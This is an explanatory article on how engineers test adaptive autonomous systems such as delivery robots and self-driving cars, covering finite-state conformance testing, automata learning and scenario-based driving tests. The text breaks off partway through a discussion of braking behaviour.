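# Testing autonomous systems that adapt: reductionist methods and complex-systems approaches

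## What it means to test a machine that can change

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot or a drone, acts without continuous human control. Engineers test one by running it under known conditions and judging what it does. They developed most of their test methods for machines that behave the same way in use as in testing. Autonomous systems often behave differently later, because some learn from experience, many receive new software, and the people around them change their habits. Engineers and military testers have therefore argued for more than a decade about how much they can learn from a test about later behaviour.

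Suppose a tester sends a small pavement delivery robot towards a cardboard figure forty times in March, at 1.5 metres per second on dry, level ground. Each time, it stops within the 1.2 metres its specification allows. In June the robot works in a busy shopping street. How well the March result predicts its stopping there depends on what has changed since the test and on how the tester obtained the result.

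### What a test establishes

The system under test is the machine, or the part of it, being tested. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) describes a test as a stimulus followed by an observation. It defines a stimulus as anything that can alter the observable behaviour, so the robot's battery charge and the contents of its memory count as well as the cardboard figure. The oracle is the rule or person that decides whether the system passed, which here is a tape measure and a limit of 1.2 metres. Many tasks lack such a clear standard. If the robot makes a detour round a crowd, for example, nobody has written down the correct detour. Coverage is the share of relevant conditions or behaviours that a set of tests has exercised, so forty runs on one surface at one speed cover very little.

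Tests cover only a small share of the possible inputs, even for simple devices. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. It accepts 2<sup>54</sup> pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, a complete test would take more than 10,000 years. This is the reasoning behind the maxim that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception. When there are few enough possible inputs to try them all, a clean run does prove the function correct. But the proof applies only to the function that was tested, and it no longer holds if the machine later answers the same input differently.

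Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure, because a tester who sees only its inputs and outputs can check only a sample of its behavior.

### Taking the machine apart

Reductionist testing splits a system or its operating conditions into parts, tests each part under controlled conditions and infers the behaviour of the whole. With the delivery robot, the tester might split stopping into two jobs, noticing the figure and braking. The tester then holds the slope, the load and the battery charge constant and varies one factor, say the speed. Suppose that the detector takes $t = 0.3$ seconds to register the figure and that the brakes slow the robot by $a = 2.5$ metres per second squared. Recombining the parts gives a stopping distance of

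$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

which at $v = 1.5$ metres per second comes to 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 metres. The formula also gives an answer for speeds that nobody tried. That is the attraction of the method: a few measurements on parts stand in for a great many trials of the whole.

Adding up the test results for each part gives the right answer for the whole machine only if the parts behave in the machine as they did on the bench. Lecture slides from AVIATE (2024), an aviation research centre at the University of Illinois, list the assumptions behind this method: each part operates independently and acts the same alone as in the whole, feedback loops and nonlinear interactions play no role, and engineers can examine interactions two at a time. A robot can violate these assumptions in ordinary operation. For example, hard braking tips its body forward, the camera briefly loses sight of the figure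 it is braking for, and the software releases the brake. Bench tests of the detector and the brakes separately would not have revealed this failure.

Small chances of error in the parts of a program also compound. Dijkstra put the chance that a program of $N$ parts is correct at roughly $p^N$, where $p$ is the chance that each part is correct. With a thousand parts, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, the program has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct.

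Ordinary practice accounts for some of this by ending with tests of the complete machine. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021) describes a common sequence, the V-model, in which engineers test single units of code first, then components and their integration, and then the entire system in simulation, on a test ground and in the real world. Few testers are therefore reductionists throughout, but even the last stage tests the machine only as it is at the time.

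### Where change comes from

*Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2019) treats a system as a mapping from situations to behaviours by way of an internal state. In simplified form, this is $y = f(x, z)$, where $x$ is the situation the robot meets, $z$ is its stored state and $y$ is what it does. Any of these can change between March and June, and four sources of change need separate treatment.

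Memory within a run alters $z$. A robot whose wheels slip on wet leaves may lower its estimate of grip for the rest of the trip and brake earlier, so it responds differently to the same figure at noon than it did at nine. If the stored estimate is also the same, however, the response is the same every time. The braking software is therefore still a rule-based component, meaning a part that always responds the same way to a given input and internal state, whether programmers wrote it or training produced it. Testers can cope with memory if the machine has what Barr and colleagues call a reliable reset, a stimulus that returns a component to its start state.

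Learning on board changes $f$, and the reset does not undo the change. Engineers distinguish a learned system, which developers train and then freeze, from a learning system, which keeps changing in use. A pedestrian detector trained on a million photographs and then frozen is a learned system, while a robot that adjusts its braking point after each delivery is a learning system. Two such robots that were identical when they left the factory may later stop at different distances.

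Updates by the developer replace $f$ with another function, often overnight. If the June software contains a larger detector that needs 0.6 seconds, the formula gives 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35 metres and the robot breaks its limit. If the update didn't change the brakes, the March figure for them still holds, so the tester can keep half of the old work. An update also has a date and a version number, so the tester knows when to start again, but learning on board has neither.

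The surroundings can adapt while $f$ and $z$ stay the same. For example, pedestrians discover that the robot always gives way and start stepping out half a metre in front of it. In war, the surroundings include an enemy looking for weaknesses. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the US Defense Department, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) advise testers to measure how quickly adversaries can find ways to exploit a system and compare that with how quickly its owners can respond.

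A machine adapts when its response to the same situation changes because of its own experience, an update or a change in its stored state. The pedestrians also adapt, by forming new habits, but they were not on the test track.

### Complicated systems and complex ones

These changes reinforce one another. Pedestrians crowd the robot, the robot logs the near misses, the developer retrains the detector on the logs, the robot brakes earlier, and the pedestrians crowd it more. The whole street, including the robot, is then a complex adaptive system, which means it has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings.

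In *The Future of Test and Evaluation*, Luther (2021), a flight tester who worked on Australian military aircraft and Gulfstream jets, distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones by whether testing can be finished. Testing a complicated system in every combination of its modes takes a long time but can be finished, because someone can list the combinations. A complex system shows emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that no part shows when tested alone, so taking the system apart hides the property the tester is looking for.

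Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) describes how a hundred army ants on the ground walk in circles until they starve or die of exhaustion, while a colony of tens of thousands swarms over prey and builds bridges across gaps. Studying a single ant would not have led anyone to expect the bridges. But the same chapter gives two examples that weaken the argument. A gas has a temperature and a pressure, which no single molecule has, and physicists eventually derived both from the statistics of molecules. Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, seemed irreducible until theorists treated pairs of electrons, rather than single electrons, as the parts. Complexity is therefore a matter of degree and depends partly on what observers know. A tester who calls a behaviour emergent may have divided the system into the wrong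 parts.

Emergence and adaptation are also different things, though writers on testing often run them together, and a system can defy prediction without adapting at all. The textbook's example is the logistic map, a simple model of a population that grows and then runs short of food:

$$x_{n+1} = r x_n (1 - x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the population in generation $n$, as a share of the largest possible, and $r$ is the growth rate. At $r = 3.2$ the population settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, from almost any starting value. At $r = 3.8$ a tiny difference in the starting population produces a quite different history. Someone who knew the equation exactly, and had measured the starting population to one part in a million, still could not forecast the fiftieth generation, even though the rule never changes. So it is possible to know a machine's rules and still be unable to predict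 its future, even if the machine learns nothing.

Complex-systems testing uses simulation, experiment or observation in service to study how the whole system and its surroundings influence each other over time. This broader scope makes tests somewhat less repeatable. *Everything is fragmented*, an article on complex adaptive systems in the trade magazine KMWorld, emphasises that a complex system that has evolved together with its surroundings cannot return to its starting point. A tester can wipe a robot's memory between runs, but cannot undo the robot's effects on the street where it operates.

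### What practitioners count as adaptation

People who build and test these machines disagree about how much a machine must be able to change to count as autonomous. Song and colleagues read 45 papers, held a focus group with eight participants in April 2020 and then interviewed five practitioners from the car, mobility and manufacturing industries. Some interviewees regarded self-evolution, in which the system develops behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed, as essential to an autonomous system. But two software architects from the mobility sector, each with more than twenty years' experience, held that a rule-based system is autonomous as long as it handles its tasks intelligently on its own. The researchers interpret the disagreement as being about levels of autonomy, with self-evolution as the highest.

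The two kinds of adaptation require very different testing. A rule-based system adapts by choosing among responses already in its program. Song and colleagues found that engineers commonly use formal methods and tests generated from models on such systems. A self-evolving system can produce different results from the same input after deployment. Their example is a satellite that must deal with hazards for years after launch, when no engineer can step in. They conclude that unit tests, component tests and code review are inadequate for systems built on AI, and that conventional methods still take up most of the effort and money.

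The study is good evidence of how practitioners think but weaker evidence of how machines behave. The focus group came from a network of testers in southern Sweden, the interviewees from the researchers' own contacts, and the statement about changing results from earlier literature. The paper also fails to separate systems that have finished learning from those that are still learning when it treats a pre-trained model's behaviour as dependent on data acquired in operation. A frozen network may be impossible to interpret and may fail on unfamiliar images, but these problems of opacity and coverage don't depend on the network changing over time.

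### How military testers came to doubt their methods

Armed forces faced this problem early because they planned to buy so many of these machines. In March 2012 Roske, Kohlberg and Wagner (2012), in *Autonomous Systems Challenges to Test and Evaluation*, told an American defence-industry conference that traditional testing would not be sufficient for autonomous systems. They objected that the usual definitions of autonomy, such as performing tasks without human control, describe merely automated systems such as elevators, which were not the challenge for testing. They defined an automated system as one that makes prescribed decisions in conditions that people understand, and an autonomous system as one that makes adaptive decisions, in unpredictable ways and in unpredictable conditions.

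Their proposal was still partly reductionist. They wanted designers to build firm boundaries between perception, decision-making and execution, so that testers could examine each separately and find out which had caused a failure. They thought traditional methods could handle execution easily enough. Perception was harder to test, but testers could at least compare what the machine perceived with what was actually there. They saw no equivalent truth against which to check decisions, and the decision-making algorithm might keep evolving during the test. To test decision-making, they called for a new scientific foundation that would combine control theory, complexity science and the design of experiments, the statistical planning of which tests to run.

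The Pentagon's office for developmental testing (DTE&A) sponsored its first workshop on the subject in 2015 and others in 2019 and 2022, according to its *Autonomous Systems* page. Much of the detailed argument came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. The institute holds that normal testing cannot cover every decision an autonomous system might face. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, by its researchers Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), warns that the test phase may never end for a system that learns. It proposes licensing such systems for stated missions and conditions, with periodic recertification.

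Porter and colleagues, at the same institute, were less inclined to start afresh. They argued that testers must still identify the tasks, the measurable outcomes, the conditions that affect them and the test points that allow inference across those conditions, but that autonomy makes the standard techniques for doing so less effective. They also reported that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes to declare whether they involved AI, it received no replies, although by its own count several hundred did. By September 2025, guidance from the Department of Defense (2025) included continuous testing and runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller when the controller is about to cross a safety limit.

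### The claim and the people who hold it

The claim under examination is that reductionist tests can reveal the rule-based part of an autonomous system's behaviour, but that testers need complex-systems testing to learn how the system will adapt later.

Roske and colleagues come closest to combining the two approaches, with traditional tests for execution and complexity science for decisions. Luther goes further and calls traditional testing of a truly complex system ultimately futile. Gabor and colleagues conclude that the tests must adapt too, with the system and its test suite each adapting to beat the other. The more recent *Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), written at the US National Security Agency, proposes testing "complex adaptive AI-enabled systems" in place, under real-world conditions.

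These writers do not all raise the same objection, and evidence for one objection is not automatically evidence for another. Luther's rests on emergence and would stand even if no machine ever learned. Tate and colleagues object because machines learn, which would be a problem even for a single robot in an empty hall.

The first half is also a stronger claim than it may seem. Dijkstra's multiplier does not adapt, yet no one could establish its behaviour by trying inputs from outside. A tester can discover fixed rules only if they can see the structure or choose the experiments well.

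Learning usually follows a rule of its own. Gabor and colleagues define a self-adaptive system by the sequence $S_i = S_0 \otimes S_{i-1}$, in which a fixed improvement procedure, contained in the original system $S_0$, produces each version from the one before. Their definition requires every version to do at least as well as its predecessor, but a tester cannot assume this, since machines can also learn to do worse. Because the procedure itself does not change, a tester can give it chosen experiences under controlled conditions and record the results. For a robot that learns, the March braking result clearly does not by itself carry over to June. It is harder to say whether controlled tests of the learning procedure could narrow down what the robot will do in June, because the tests cannot supply the experiences the robot will have on the street.

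## Recovering fixed rules by experiment

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have studied what a person can learn about an unknown machine by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. Their results are relevant to the first half of the claim, that reductionist tests can reveal rule-based behaviour. They usually study finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states and a fixed table that gives the output and the next state for each state and input. Any rule-based component with a limited memory fits this description. Testers can recover its whole table by experiment, but only if they know an upper limit on the number of states.

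### A braking controller with three states

Suppose the delivery robot's detector sends its braking controller ten readings a second, each either "obstacle" or "clear". Single readings are often wrong, so the designers want the robot to brake only after two obstacle readings in a row, and to drive off again only after two clear ones. Three states are enough:

| State | On an obstacle reading | On a clear reading |
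|---|---|---|
| Cruising | drives, goes to Alert | drives, stays in Cruising |
| Alert | brakes, goes to Holding | drives, goes to Cruising |
| Holding | brakes, stays in Holding | brakes, goes to Alert |

A tester sees the robot drive or brake but doesn't see its state. In a 1956 paper of thought experiments, Edward F. Moore showed that this limits even a tester who has the full table. *Automata* retells his example and compares his result to the uncertainty principle in physics. For any two states of Moore's machine, some experiment tells them apart, but no single experiment identifies the starting state.

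The braking controller has the same property. An obstacle reading distinguishes Cruising from Alert, because the robot brakes in Alert but not in Cruising. But the robot brakes and ends up in Holding whether it started in Alert or Holding, so no later input can reveal which it was. A clear reading makes Cruising and Alert indistinguishable in the same way. The tester therefore needs to reset the controller between experiments.

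### Checking the controller against its table

Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, credit M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow with independently finding the W-method in the 1970s. The method is an efficient way to check a machine against its specification. Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, divide it into three stages. The braking controller can illustrate them, with *o* standing for an obstacle reading and *c* for a clear one.

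The tester begins with a sequence that reaches each state: no input for Cruising, *o* for Alert and *oo* for Holding. The tester then extends each sequence by every possible input, which exercises all six entries in the table. Finally, the tester adds inputs that identify the state the controller has reached. This takes two runs, one ending in *o* and one in *c*, because the controller responds to these inputs with drive and drive in Cruising, brake and drive in Alert, and brake and brake in Holding. After the tester drops every sequence that begins a longer one, eight tests remain: *co*, *cc*, *oco*, *occ*, *oooo*, *oooc*, *ooco* and *oocc*. They contain 26 readings, which take less than three seconds of robot time, plus the resets.

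The last stage catches errors that don't show in the output of the faulty step. Suppose a programmer mistakenly sends the controller from Holding straight to Cruising on one clear reading. The robot still brakes on that reading, as it should, but on the next reading in the test *ooco*, it drives when it should brake.

If the controller passes all eight tests and has no more than three states, it gives the right output for every possible sequence of readings, however long. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) stresses how strong this guarantee is, since there are infinitely many such sequences. The guarantee is compatible with Dijkstra's maxim that testing never shows the absence of bugs, because it depends on the assumption about the number of states.

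Suppose the assumption is false because someone has added a time-out. After the fourth obstacle reading in a row, the brake still holds but the controller returns to Cruising. This takes only one extra state, which records that the robot has been holding for a while. The faulty controller passes all eight tests, but on the fifth reading the robot drives even though a person is still in front of it.

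The remedy is to allow for the extra state by inserting one more arbitrary input in the middle stage. That gives sixteen tests, including *ooooo*, which exposes the fault. In general, if the specification has $n$ states, the actual machine has at most $m$, and there are $k$ possible inputs, then according to Larrauri and Bloem the number of tests grows in the worst case in proportion to

$$n^2\,k^{\,m-n+1}$$

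With five inputs, the second factor is 5 if there are no extra states and $5^6$, or 15,625, if there are five possible extra states. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) notes that the total length of the tests grows by the same factor. Larrauri and Bloem add that this growth is unavoidable and that no later method beats the W-method in the worst case. A combination lock, which Moore also considered, shows why. If a machine does something unusual only after one particular sequence, a tester who knows nothing about that sequence may have to try every possible one.

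Extra states are also easy to add by accident. Vaandrager and Melse note that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. One hidden flag could turn the braking controller's three states into six, and the complete suite would then have 64 tests. They doubt that testers can usually justify a small bound on the number of extra states without looking inside the machine.

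Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption, that every state of the actual machine lies within a few inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. They prove that existing suites, including the W-method's, cover all machines of this kind. For a published model of a FreeBSD internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, a suite designed to allow for two extra states covers machines with up to 9,309 states, provided the extra ones are at most two inputs away. The braking time-out satisfies this condition, since its extra state is one reading beyond Holding. They leave open how often real faults satisfy it, but they cite experiments by Hübner, Huang and Peleska, who planted faults in an airbag controller and a speed monitor. W-method suites detected more of these faults than random tests did, even when the faulty program broke the assumption about states.

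*Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that for some classes of system the W-method can miss faults unless testers use a stricter rule to choose the inputs that identify states.

### Learning the table from the machine

Often the tester has the machine but no table to check it against. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that builds the table from experiments. It records what the machine does after each sequence it has tried, and treats two sequences as leading to the same state until some experiment separates them. On the braking controller it produces this record:

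| Readings so far | Response to *o* next | Response to *c* next | Inferred state |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | drive | drive | 1 |
| *o* | brake | drive | 2 |
| *oo* | brake | brake | 3 |
| *c* | drive | drive | 1 |
| *oc* | drive | drive | 1 |
| *ooo* | brake | brake | 3 |
| *ooc* | brake | drive | 2 |

The algorithm starts with the empty sequence and tries each single input after it. The row for *c* matches the starting row, so the algorithm adds no state. The row for *o* is new and becomes a second state, so the algorithm tries each input after *o*. The row for *oo* is also new and becomes a third state. Extending *oo* produces only existing rows, so the algorithm stops and builds a three-state machine from the rows. It has used the same eight sequences as the W-method, not counting the shorter sequences contained in them.

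The algorithm must still check whether its machine is correct. Angluin assumed a teacher who could either confirm the result or supply a sequence on which it fails. No such teacher exists for an unknown machine, so engineers use a test suite instead, such as the W-method's, and must accept its assumption about the number of states. The controller with the time-out would produce the same seven rows. The algorithm needs to be given the sequence *ooooo* to discover that *oo* and *ooo*, which had looked alike, respond differently to two more obstacle readings. It then adds a column for that experiment and splits Holding into two states.

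Selvaraj, Farooqui and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Formal Models from Autonomous Driving Software*, applied L* to software under development for a self-driving car. They chose a module with seven states that tracks a lane change after the planner requests a move to the left or right. The learned model contained a bug that the engineers already knew about, which is a useful check because engineers can find a fault by analysing a model only if the model has the fault too.

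In *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software* (2015), Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues used L*-style algorithms on a larger component, the software that manages the engine of Océ printers and copiers. The algorithms constructed candidate models well, but for some wrong candidates, none of the standard test methods found a sequence that exposed the error. The team succeeded only after implementing another algorithm. Vaandrager and Melse say that checking candidate models has become the main bottleneck in applying the technique.

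### The limit on the number of states

Moore also proved that experiments alone can never establish the missing limit on a machine's number of states. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes his result that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart. This is because, if the longest experiment had a thousand inputs, another machine could behave identically for a thousand inputs and differently on the next. Fields writes that experiments can establish the minimum number of states a machine has, but never the maximum.

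The tester must therefore get the limit from somewhere else, usually from the design. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, note that developers of safety-critical software have to make its source code available for analysis. Testers can use the code to check how many states the program has without running it. Once they have confirmed the limit, passing a complete test suite proves that the program is correct with respect to its model. This proof is the strongest result in black-box testing, but it depends on inspecting the program's internals, much as Dijkstra recommended.

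### A learning machine as a large fixed machine

In the notation $y = f(x, z)$, on-board learning changed the function $f$. But the machine must store whatever it has learned, for example as the weights of a network. If $\theta$ stands for that stored material, the same behaviour can be written as

$$y = F(x, (z, \theta))$$

where $F$ is fixed and a fixed procedure changes $\theta$. Written like this, a learning system is also a finite-state machine, since a digital memory can hold only so many different contents. It simply has far more states.

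Suppose the robot counts false alarms, meaning a single obstacle reading followed by a clear one while it is cruising. After the hundredth, it requires three obstacle readings before it brakes. The robot adapts by following a fixed rule with a counter. The counter multiplies the three original states by a hundred, and a complete W-method suite for 300 states and two inputs would need more than $10^{90}$ tests. But a tester who has read the code needs only one, a hundred repetitions of *oc* followed by *oo*, which takes about twenty seconds.

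The same reasoning does not help in practice with a network that continues to learn. A million weights stored in 16 bits each can take $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ combinations of values, and no one can read the code and pick out the sequence that matters. The relevant history may also go back to the day the robot left the factory, so a bench test may be too short to show the effect. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) write in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, another study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, that it is hard even to predict which states a system might reach if it learns after fielding.

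Updates from the developer are harder to treat this way, because people write the new program later and the robot's present memory doesn't determine it. A tester could count the update as one more input, but would then have to allow for every program the developer might send.

The first half of the claim therefore needs a condition, and the second half is too broad. Experiments can fail to reveal the rules of a machine that never learns if it has a large hidden memory, and they can reveal everything about a machine that does learn if it is known to have few states. The difficulty comes from the number of states and how much of the machine's history can affect its response. The claim is still a reasonable rule of thumb because learning usually adds an enormous number of states.

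### Testing with continuous inputs

Most real controllers read speeds, distances and temperatures, which can take any value in a range. To apply the methods above, testers first have to divide these ranges into equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the controller treats the same way. They can then use one member of each class to represent the rest.

Eder and colleagues demonstrate this on the controller of an autonomous freight train. The train estimates its position from several sensors and calculates a confidence value between 0 and 1. It may travel at up to 22 metres per second if the confidence is at least 0.9, and slows to 8 metres per second if it is lower. Values of 0.93 and 0.97 can therefore be put in the same class. The inputs vary continuously, but the only commands to the engine are accelerate, coast and brake. For systems like this, the tester can replace the original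 inputs with the classes, treat the result as a finite-state machine, generate a complete test suite and then pick actual values for each test. The guarantee also holds for the original controller, as long as the classes are right and the code is no more complicated than the tester assumed.

Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of classes, so testers add boundary values. For the train, they would try confidence values of 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91. If a programmer had written "greater than 0.9" where the specification requires "at least 0.9", only the test at 0.90 would reveal the mistake.

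The number of possible combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Combinatorial designs, also called *t*-way designs, need fewer tests because they require only that every combination of values for any *t* factors appears in some test. For example, the delivery robot's stopping distance might depend on whether the surface is dry or wet, whether it is day or night, and whether the load is empty or full. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values: dry, day and empty; dry, night and full; wet, day and full; wet, night and empty. For ten such factors, six tests can cover all the pairs, compared with 1,024 for all the combinations. This approach assumes that no important fault depends on a combination of more than *t* factors. The four tests above don't include a full load on a wet surface at night, so the tester would miss a failure that occurs only under those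 conditions.

These methods work well on functions such as anti-lock brakes. Sparrow and colleagues explain that an anti-lock system decides whether to pump the brakes by comparing an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold. The system has few relevant inputs, the threshold determines the classes, and a tester can examine the region around it closely. Testing every combination of ten settings for each of three factors takes only a thousand runs, but with twelve factors it takes a trillion.

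Sparrow and colleagues expect cars to cross the line gradually, as designers combine more sensors and automate more of the steering and braking. They argue that the usual statistical designs cannot guarantee adequate coverage of advanced autonomous systems, because the systems' responses are too nonlinear. Testers also can't rely on a random sample, because they don't know how often each situation will occur in use.

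### Psychological experiments on neural networks

Equivalence classes are hard to define for a deep neural network. A tester may put all pictures of a partly hidden pedestrian in one class, but the network may not process them alike. Utesch, Brandies and colleagues, in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars* (2020), observe that such a network always makes the same decision for identical inputs, but two scenes that look the same to a person can be very different inputs to the network. Reading the source code helps little, because it describes how the network learns, while the trained weights determine its decisions.

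They suggest borrowing the methods of experimental psychology, which has long studied a system it could not see inside. Their example is human memory. Psychologists asked people to learn nonsense syllables and measured how quickly they forgot them. They also found that people could repeat only a handful of items straight away, and that a long row of digits was easier to recall when the experimenters grouped the digits. From many such results, psychologists built a model with separate short-term and long-term stores. The model predicts what people will find hard to remember, even though it doesn't describe the brain's circuitry.

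To test a self-driving car, the tester would present traffic signs, lane markings, obstacles and other road users with different parts hidden, and record whether the car steered, slowed or braked as expected. Suppose the car stops for a pedestrian when up to 60 per cent of the body is hidden but not at 80 per cent. The tester might suspect that a certain share of the outline must be visible for the car to stop. A further experiment could keep that share constant while hiding the legs in some trials and the head in others. If the car fails only when the legs are hidden, the first explanation was wrong. Through such experiments, the tester gradually builds a model that predicts how the car will respond to untested scenes.

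This is still reductionist testing, since it varies one factor at a time, but it aims to establish a general ability rather than a list of passed cases. It also assumes that the systems being studied are similar and change slowly, which is a safer assumption for people than for networks. Human brains are broadly alike and change slowly, so a finding about memory from one laboratory usually applies elsewhere. Utesch and colleagues acknowledged that their results would hold for only one software version, because an update can remove an ability the car had before. They hoped that standard experiments would make retesting quicker, but said that researchers still needed to establish whether their proposal was useful for evaluating cars.

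### Keeping the rules in a separate layer

Designers can also make a system easier to test by separating the parts that follow explicit rules from the parts a network has learned. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes building autonomous systems in layers and certifying them layer by layer. In the delivery robot, a trained network could handle perception and pass its output to a separate rule layer, which decides whether to stop. The three-state controller is a rule layer small enough for a tester with access to its code to check completely, and the result remains valid when the developer replaces the detector.

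Separating a system into layers also helps the tester trace a failure to its cause, as Roske and colleagues argued. Fisher and colleagues distinguish a car that speeds because it has stored the wrong speed limit from one that speeds because it has calculated that this will prevent a crash. The two cases look the same from the roadside, but the tester can tell them apart if the layers record what they pass to each other. Sparrow and colleagues also want testers to have access to these internal steps, but they caution that some AI systems have no clean division between perceiving, reasoning and choosing. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no separate rule layer to test.

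Testing is also harder when a component's inputs come from another component. Larrauri and Bloem developed a method for this arrangement. If the tester has a full model of the first component, the test suite for the second needs to include only the input sequences that the first can produce. In their experiments, the method handled combinations of up to a thousand states. However, nobody has such a model of a neural detector, and the smaller suite is sufficient only as long as the first component stays the same.

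Suppose the March detector always reports an obstacle for at least half a second at a time. The tester could reasonably leave out isolated obstacle readings. The June detector is more sensitive but flickers, and reports a person standing in the road as *ocococ*. The controller never receives two obstacle readings in a row, so the robot drives into the person, even though the controller follows its table exactly, as the full suite of eight tests would confirm.

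## Why tests of parts do not add up for driving software

A car moves continuously among other moving things, so engineers rarely test its software by working through a table of states. They usually divide driving into short scenes, test the software in each and infer how it will handle a whole journey. This is reductionist testing that divides the operating conditions instead of the machine. The inference depends on assumptions about how a result in one scene carries over to another. Most of the driving software that researchers have checked violates these assumptions, even though it does not learn while in use.

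### What a scenario contains

Testers build scenes because a car driving at random may seldom meet the situations that matter. Li, Sifakis and colleagues note in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that the ten maps built into Carla, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts in total. In scenario-based testing, the tester can put the car at a roundabout in every run.

A scenario has a static part (the road layout, the signs and the number of other moving objects) and a dynamic part (how everything moves). The tester chooses the car's starting position and speed and the movements of the other objects, and the car's software drives from there. An oracle then checks every moment of the run against rules such as "no collision" and "no entry on a red light", and gives a verdict on each rule.

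For example, a car has to cross a main road at a yield sign. It is 24 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 10 metres per second. Another vehicle approaches along the main road at 20 metres per second, and a van has stopped on the far side, in the car's path. Four numbers define the test: the car's speed and the distances of the car, the other vehicle and the van from the crossing point.

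The car can wait or go first. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches the crossing point after 2 seconds at 14 metres per second. The other vehicle covers 40 metres in that time. If the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, it then needs 14²/(2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop behind the van. If we treat the vehicles as points, going first is safe only if the other vehicle starts at least 40 metres away and the van is at least 14 metres beyond the crossing.

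### Tests that give the wrong verdict

If the other vehicle starts more than 48 metres away, the car can cross ahead of it without changing speed, so even software that ignored the main road would pass this test. Li and colleagues call this false acceptance. In their example, two vehicles merge at the same speed and collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at once. A car that never changes speed passes every such test in which the two starting distances differ by more than 10 metres. They therefore count a test as relevant only if the car has to change its speed to pass. For going first at the yield sign, the only relevant tests are those in which the other vehicle starts between 40 and 48 metres away.

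The opposite error is false rejection, in which the tester rejects software for failing an impossible test. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 7 metres to stop. If the tester starts it at that speed 5 metres from the crossing point, just as another vehicle is about to arrive there, no software could prevent the crash.

Programs that automatically generate difficult tests produce many such crashes. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of one of these programs, AV-Fuzzer, in which the surrounding vehicles were at fault in 151 of 192 accidents. In another set of tests, the other vehicles kept to preset paths at constant speed and were at fault in all 1,109 accidents. The same team's *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) found a similar problem in the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software whose scoring does not separate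 avoidable from unavoidable accidents. The car under test could not be held responsible for 25 of the 104 accidents. The remedy is to calculate beforehand, from the car's acceleration and braking, whether any safe response exists.

### Two assumptions that let a few tests stand for many

With ten values for each of the four numbers, the yield sign alone needs 10,000 tests. Combinatorial designs would need fewer, but whether the car can safely go first may depend on all four numbers at once. Testers usually save effort instead by assuming that some results imply others. Li and colleagues identify two such assumptions.

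A rational autopilot is one that, if it passes a hard test, also passes easier ones. "Rational" here refers only to the consistency of its results and implies nothing about thought. For the same road layout, one test is easier than another if every safe response to the harder test is also safe in the easier one. For example, moving the other vehicle from 40 to 45 metres away keeps all of the car's safe responses and adds new ones. A rational autopilot that passes with the vehicle at 40 metres and the van at 14 will therefore also pass whenever both are further away.

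Engineers have long tested ordinary computer systems under selected conditions, such as maximum load, and assumed that the results hold under others. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) observes that people make a similar assumption about human drivers. An examiner watches a learner drive for a short time and assumes the learner understands traffic well enough to drive on other roads.

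If a determinate autopilot completes a manoeuvre safely from one starting state, it also does so when started from any state it passed through on the way. A deterministic program, which does exactly the same thing every time it starts from a given state, can still lack determinacy.

### One braking test or many

Braking shows the difference most clearly. If a car slows at a constant rate $b$ from a speed $v_0$, its speed $v$ after a distance $x$ follows from

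$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2bx$$

A car that brakes at $b = 5$ metres per second squared from 20 metres per second stops in 40 metres. After 17.5 metres it has slowed to 15 metres per second and has 22.5 metres left, the same distance a car needs if it begins braking at 15 metres per second.

This holds for every point on the way. If the speed is $v_i$ after a distance $x_i$, then starting again from there gives

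$$v^2 = v_i^2 - 2b(x - x_i) = v_0^2 - 2bx$$

which is the original curve. One successful test from the highest speed therefore covers all the lower speeds along it.

Apollo, an open-source autopilot from the Chinese company Baidu, instead builds up its deceleration gradually, by at most 4 metres per second squared each second, to a maximum of 6. A car that starts braking at 15 metres per second therefore takes 1.5 seconds to reach full braking and travels about 20 metres in that time. A car that started braking at 20 metres per second has already completed this build-up by the time it slows to 15.

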